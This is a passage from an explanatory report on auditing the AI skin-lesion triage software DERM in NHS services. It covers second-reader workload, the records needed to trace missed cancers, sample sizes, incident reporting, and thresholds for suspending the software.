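The patient's history gives the dermatologist some independent information, but the photographs are the same ones the AI analysed, and the dermatologist can tell the AI's answer from the queue. The dermatologist needs to be able to request another picture, telephone the patient or arrange an examination to settle a doubt. If the only choices are "agree" and "disagree", the dermatologist has to guess about anything the photographs don't show.

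A doctor who reviews sixty moles in three hours has three minutes for each, including the history and any notes. That may be enough for an obviously harmless mole, but nobody has established a safe minimum. Fees hint at how much time a service expects to buy. Marsden and colleagues priced a ten-minute remote review at £115.44, and at that rate the £17 fee for Skin Analytics' second read would pay for about a minute and a half. It would pay for more if the £115.44 includes many costs besides the dermatologist's time. A hospital should still ask how long the readers actually spend.

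A doctor needs more than a dermatology qualification to review the software's assessments competently. They must be good at interpreting dermoscopic photographs, including those of darker skin, and know which errors the software tends to make. They should also know which lesions it must not assess, so that they can spot, for example, a mole on the sole of the foot that should not have entered the queue.

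The authority to override the AI is easy to grant on paper, but using it creates work for colleagues. A reader who recalls 40% of patients, as some English readers did, sends 24 of the 60 reviewed in a three-hour session for another opinion. If a hospital dermatologist spends ten minutes on each, that adds four hours of work. The hospital then has a reason to press for fewer recalls. It can reasonably question a reader whose recalls almost never turn out to be cancer, but a target for agreement with the AI would penalise the disagreements it pays the reader to raise. The reader's authority is also limited where a hospital dermatologist can still discharge the patient after an override, because the dermatologist then makes the final decision.

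Feedback is the hardest condition to meet. A dermatologist who reviews 5,000 cleared moles a year would encounter about 23 cancers. One who catches three in five would find 14 and miss nine, and would also recall about 2,000 patients, nearly all of whom have nothing serious. The recall results arrive within weeks and make the dermatologist look too cautious. The nine missed cancers may not be discovered for a year or more, possibly at another hospital. Unless the service traces them, the dermatologist learns only from the false alarms and may start recalling fewer of the patients who need it.

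If this dermatologist then clears a melanoma, the fair response depends on what happened. If the photograph showed clear warning signs and the dermatologist had time to study it, they should answer for the mistake. If the hospital had raised the session from 60 moles to 180, leaving one minute for each, the hospital bears most of the responsibility, and the dermatologist should answer mainly for whether they objected. If the melanoma looked exactly like an ordinary mole and all five conditions were in place, nobody may deserve blame. The patient would still be owed an explanation, and the hospital would still need to check whether its software and readers had missed others like it.

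## How can a service find and trace its own errors?

To trace an error, a service needs a record of the image, the software's settings and each person's decision. It also has to follow the patients it discharged, often for more than a year, to find missed cancers. A single hospital sees too few melanomas to measure the software's accuracy quickly, so hospitals need to pool their results. In England, DERM's manufacturer collects and analyses much of this evidence, so hospitals' own audits are an important check.

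### What to keep for each case

Consider again the woman who got an all-clear a year before a surgeon removed her melanoma. The discharge letter and the label "benign" would not explain what went wrong. The hospital would need these records:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Original images, camera and lens | Could anyone have seen the cancer, and did staff use approved equipment? |
| Patient's history and skin type, lesion's position | Should the AI have assessed this lesion? |
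| Software version, thresholds and scores | How close was the AI to flagging it? |
| Output exactly as displayed | What did the dermatologist see? |
| Dermatologist's opinion before and after the output | Did the AI change the decision? |
| Reason for any override | Was the decision sensible at the time? |
| Times of opening and deciding | Did anyone have long enough to look? |
| Final diagnosis, its date and its source | Was there a cancer, and who confirmed it? |

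The remedy depends on the answers. If the melanoma threshold was 0.10 and the mole scored 0.09, a slightly lower threshold would have caught it. If the mole scored 0.001, a threshold low enough to catch it would probably flag far too many harmless moles, so the company might have to retrain the software instead. If the dermatologist first wrote "possible melanoma" and changed this after seeing the AI's label, the label probably contributed to the mistake.

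NHS England describes DERM as a fixed algorithm, so the company should get the same result if it runs a stored image through the same version again. But it has to know which version it used the first time, because the same mole could receive different labels before and after an update. Thomas and colleagues found that the share of benign lesions DERM cleared in Birmingham rose from 49% to 73% after an update in April 2022.

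The records needed to trace errors can be incomplete. Birmingham staff had not recorded skin type for 3,807 of the 7,220 lesions in that study, which makes it hard to check whether the software misses more cancers in darker skin. In Salford, Earnshaw and colleagues had to leave out referrals whose AI report was missing from the hospital's system. One hospital told NHS England's evaluators that it wanted DERM's images in its main patient records, so that staff could find them if a patient came back.

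Routine checks of these records can also reveal mistakes not caused by the algorithm. The company's audit in Birmingham and West Suffolk found that staff had taken a few pictures with an unapproved lens. Dermatologists at another hospital check the patient's identity and the lesion's position in DERM's reports against the hospital's own records, because even a correct result is dangerous if it is matched to the wrong lesion.

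Recorded times are useful but easy to over-interpret. NHS England's evaluators used the gap between one review and the next to estimate that hospital consultants spent seven minutes on each lesion, though averages ranged from 3.6 to 17 minutes across organisations. A ten-second gap would be a warning sign, but a ten-minute gap is ambiguous because it could include time spent on other work, such as a telephone call about another patient, as well as the review itself.

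### Why missed cancers surface slowly

A clinic visit or biopsy usually reveals a false alarm within weeks. The service learns of a missed cancer only if the patient notices a change and returns, a doctor takes a biopsy, and somebody connects the result to the earlier all-clear.

Until then, the software looks more accurate than it is. If the service in the earlier example of 10,000 referrals traces only six of the AI's 30 missed cancers, it will calculate a sensitivity of 99% instead of the true 95%, and if it traces none, it will calculate 100%.

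The length of follow-up therefore matters. Thomas and colleagues counted a returning cancer as a miss only if the patient came back within six months. Before their study began, four lesions in Birmingham had come back and proved to be cancer, only one of them within six months. DERM had not cleared any of the four, but a six-month limit would have excluded three of them.

Biopsy results can also arrive too late for a study. In a 2024 commentary on the work of Thomas and colleagues, Anderson, Lo and Guitera noted that recorded cancers fell from 15.9% of cases to 8.0% in Birmingham when the newer version of DERM came in, and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. They suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers analysed the data. If the true cancer rate had stayed the same, about 460 cancers were missing from the later figures. This possible gap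 makes it less reassuring that second readers found no cancers among the 734 discharges by the newer version that they overturned.

### Where to look for them

The cheapest method is to send every biopsy result back to the service and compare it with the AI's label. Earnshaw and colleagues argue that developers should use these results, rather than clinicians' diagnoses, to improve the software, because dermatologists are often wrong about the exact diagnosis. But few cleared patients have a biopsy, so this method reveals many false alarms and few missed cancers.

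A service can also search for patients who return with the same lesion. Thomas and colleagues recommend doing this actively and asking whether patients always come back by the same route. A search of one hospital's records will not find a melanoma that another hospital removed. One English hospital planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask whether they needed another assessment. The texts could reach people who are worried but have not called their GP, though someone whose melanoma has not visibly changed may reply that all is well.

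A national cancer registry covers patients wherever they were treated. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests using England's registry, the National Cancer Registration and Analysis Service, as a source of data on DERM. The main difficulty is matching a registered cancer to the lesion the service assessed. If the registry shows a melanoma on the back two years after an all-clear for a mole on the back, it may be a different mole. Even if it is the same mole, it may have become cancerous since the first visit. Thomas and colleagues asked their panel of dermatologists to judge this for returning patients, which was possible only because the service had kept the first image.

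These methods all find an error only after someone has diagnosed the cancer. Re-reading a random sample of cleared cases could find it sooner, but the sample has to be large. A 5% sample of the 6,610 people cleared in the example would include about 330 people and, on average, only one or two of the 30 missed cancers, with a one in five chance of including none. If the second reader recognises three in five of the cancers, the chance of finding none rises to 40%.

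The example may understate the number of misses. Walton and colleagues estimated from company data on Birmingham and London that autonomous use of the AI would wrongly discharge about 80 cancers per 10,000 lesions assessed (0.8%). Most would be basal cell carcinomas. A 5% sample would include about four of the 80.

A service that keeps the AI's scores can sample the cleared cases that came closest to the threshold, where missed cancers may be more common. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 30 missed cancers were among the closest tenth, which is 661 cases. A sample of 330 of these would be expected to include seven or eight missed cancers, for the same amount of re-reading. The service would still need to re-read some cases chosen at random from all those cleared, because a melanoma that the AI scored as clearly benign would never be in the near-threshold sample.

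Finally, a service can place images of known cancers in the queue, as researchers did in the mammography experiment described earlier. If a reader catches 30 of 50 planted cancers, the service can estimate that the reader catches 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. The planted cases should be cancers that the AI has missed, since typical melanomas would be too easy to catch. Staff must also make sure that nobody sends out appointments for the planted cases.

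Planted cases test the human reader, not the AI, so they are useless where nobody reviews the cleared lesions. The company can test DERM itself on an archive of images with confirmed diagnoses. This would show whether an update had made the software worse, but not whether a clinic had started taking poor photographs.

### How many cancers make a reliable figure?

The number of confirmed cancers needed to estimate sensitivity is approximately:

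n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For an expected sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0004, or about 456 cancers. The table converts this into referrals, assuming one lesion per referral, and adds two other goals.

| Goal | Confirmed cancers | Referrals, if 6% are cancer | Referrals for melanoma alone, if 2% are melanoma |
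|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 95% sensitivity to within 2 points | 456 | 7,600 | 22,800 |
| Estimate it to within 1 point | 1,825 | 30,400 | 91,250 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% | 185 | 3,100 | 9,250 |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the service eventually learns of every cancer, including those the AI cleared.

The company's largest evaluation, by McLauchlan and colleagues, pooled 1,889 melanomas from 31 services over two years. That was enough to estimate DERM's sensitivity for melanoma at between 96.1% and 97.6%, but this range allows only for chance, not for missed cancers that nobody had diagnosed. The services averaged 61 melanomas each over the two years. At that rate, one service could need 15 years to reach 456, and the company would probably have updated the software several times by then.

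### Who monitors DERM?

Thomas and colleagues propose that, before the software goes live, the manufacturer and the hospital agree on what counts as a cancer, how the hospital will share pathology results, and how they will investigate each miss. The manufacturer should then report performance every quarter, search for returning patients with the hospital's help, and publish its results. A panel should assign a cause to each miss, such as a lesion that the AI should not have assessed, an unusual appearance, or a failure of the AI. The causes that Thomas and colleagues list do not include a mistake by the second reader.

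They suggest dropping the second read once the AI has met its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites. At West Suffolk, the newer version of DERM caught all 18 recorded melanomas, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could still have been as low as 82%. Adding Birmingham's 58 melanomas, which DERM also caught, raises that lower limit to about 95%. The suggested test is therefore reasonable if the sites are large enough and have traced their missed cancers, but Anderson and colleagues' figures cast doubt on whether they have traced them.

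NICE's plan makes Skin Analytics responsible for collecting and analysing the evidence that NICE will use to decide on routine adoption. The company should record cases where DERM and existing practice disagree, ideally with the reason, and state which version it tested. It must tell NICE about new safety concerns as soon as possible. The plan asks for data on diagnostic accuracy but does not separately list cancers found after discharge, even though calculating accuracy properly requires them.

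The plan also suggests tracking how often clinicians disagree with DERM, to detect automation bias. Disagreement could fall because readers are becoming complacent or because the software is improving, so the hospital would need planted cases to tell which. In March 2026, NICE moved the comparison of DERM's accuracy with ordinary teledermatology from "essential" evidence to evidence that would only support its decision. NICE could therefore recommend routine use without better evidence on whether DERM misses more cancers than a remote dermatologist does.

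NHS England has set up an independent data oversight group to advise on which measures to collect and how to design studies. Its advice could stop hospitals from counting missed cancers in incompatible ways, but its stated job does not include investigating individual cases or ordering a hospital to stop using the software.

### When the manufacturer holds the data

Skin Analytics has good reasons to hold monitoring data. It knows the software best, and it can spot a fault that appears at several hospitals before any one of them would. But it also sells the software, so it stands to lose business if the results are bad.

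The company funded the study by Thomas and colleagues and took part in the design, the analysis and the decision to publish. Researchers who want the data must apply to two of the company's employees. Walton and colleagues had to remove the Leicester counts, and even the pooled accuracy from the published studies, from their published report as confidential.

Hospitals also have a financial reason to share data with Skin Analytics. NHS England's evaluators listed a price of £4,200 per 10,000 residents, with £250 off for hospitals that let the company use their pathology results for training. Sharing is useful because the company can't identify misses without those results, but a hospital should keep its own complete copy.

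A hospital can also check the software independently, as Salford's clinicians did using their own medical records. A small audit like this cannot measure sensitivity precisely, but the company does not control whether it is published. To get results pooled across hospitals, they could require the company to publish, on dates agreed in advance, how many patients each version cleared, how many of them have been followed for two years, and how many turned out to have cancer. Fixed dates would make it harder for the company to delay unfavourable results.

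### Reporting an incident

In the UK, staff and patients can report a suspected problem with a medical device to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through the Yellow Card scheme. Manufacturers must by law report serious incidents. Since June 2025, those selling in Great Britain have had to do so within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and within two days for a serious threat to public health.

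In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. Doctors' offices have no such duty, which matters for DermaSensor, the handheld device described earlier, because it is meant for primary care.

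These deadlines start only when someone learns of the problem, so they do not speed up the discovery of a missed melanoma. The company or hospital might also regard a single miss as normal performance. A regulator that receives ten reports cannot calculate a miss rate without knowing how many patients the software assessed.

Published studies provide some of the detail that a count of incidents leaves out. NHS England's evaluators reported that DERM had not flagged 40 of 835 melanomas for a dermatologist. Twenty-five were of types confined to the top layer of the skin, ten were superficial spreading melanomas, four had no specific type, and one was nodular, a type that often grows quickly. This breakdown helps a hospital judge how dangerous the misses were, but the hospital would also need the images, scores and software versions to work out why they happened.

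### When to step in

The evaluators also proposed an audit in which dermatologists would re-read 660 cleared lesions from across the participating hospitals every few months, at about £38,000 per round. Hospitals would respond if DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma had dropped below 99%, from its current 99.8%. In simulations with checks every three months, the audit took an average of 109 days to detect a fall to 98% and 45 days for a fall to 96%. With checks every six months, it took 280 and 122 days respectively.

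This alarm would sound far too late, because the software could miss a quarter of melanomas without setting it off. In the evaluators' data, DERM gave 59 of the 835 melanomas some other label, though 19 of those still went to a dermatologist. It correctly labelled 26,885 lesions as something other than melanoma. For the negative predictive value to fall to 99%, DERM would have to mislabel about 272 melanomas, a third of the total. At 97%, it would be missing practically every melanoma. The value could not fall to 96% unless melanoma became more common or DERM cleared fewer harmless lesions.

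Counting traced misses would be more sensitive. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 referrals a year normally traces six of its 30 missed cancers. It would trace 12 or more by chance in about one year in 50, so 12 is a reasonable trigger. But if the AI began missing twice as many cancers, the hospital would reach 12 in only about half of all years. Across ten such hospitals, the total would rise from about 60 to about 120, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

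Even pooled counts arrive late, so services also need early warnings. A hospital with 200 referrals a week could track the share that the AI clears each week. If this is normally 66%, chance alone would usually move it only between about 59% and 73%. A jump to 75% would justify checking the AI version, thresholds and cameras that week, though it would not prove that the AI was missing cancers.

The right response depends on the cause and on how many patients it could affect.

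| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Several missed cancers scored just below the threshold | Lower the threshold and check stored scores for other patients who would now be flagged |
| Misses or poor images cluster at one clinic | Restore the second read there and inspect the equipment and training |
| Misses rise across hospitals for no known reason | Restore the second read everywhere |
| A fault could affect any patient, such as results attached to the wrong person | Suspend the software at once |

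A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, and it is the wrong remedy for a blurred lens or a type of cancer that scores close to zero. Restoring the second read is safer while the cause is unknown, and NHS England's evaluators suggest it as a temporary measure when concern is serious. For smaller falls in performance, they suggest re-reading past cases or sampling more often. Suspension should not wait for statistical proof when one confirmed fault could put every patient at risk.

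A hospital needs to plan for this before it drops the second read. In the example, bringing the second read back would mean finding dermatologists for 6,610 extra reviews a year, or about 127 a week. The hospital should also decide in advance who can suspend the software outside office hours. After finding a fault, it has to re-read the cases cleared since the system was last known to be working and contact any patients whose all-clear may have been wrong.
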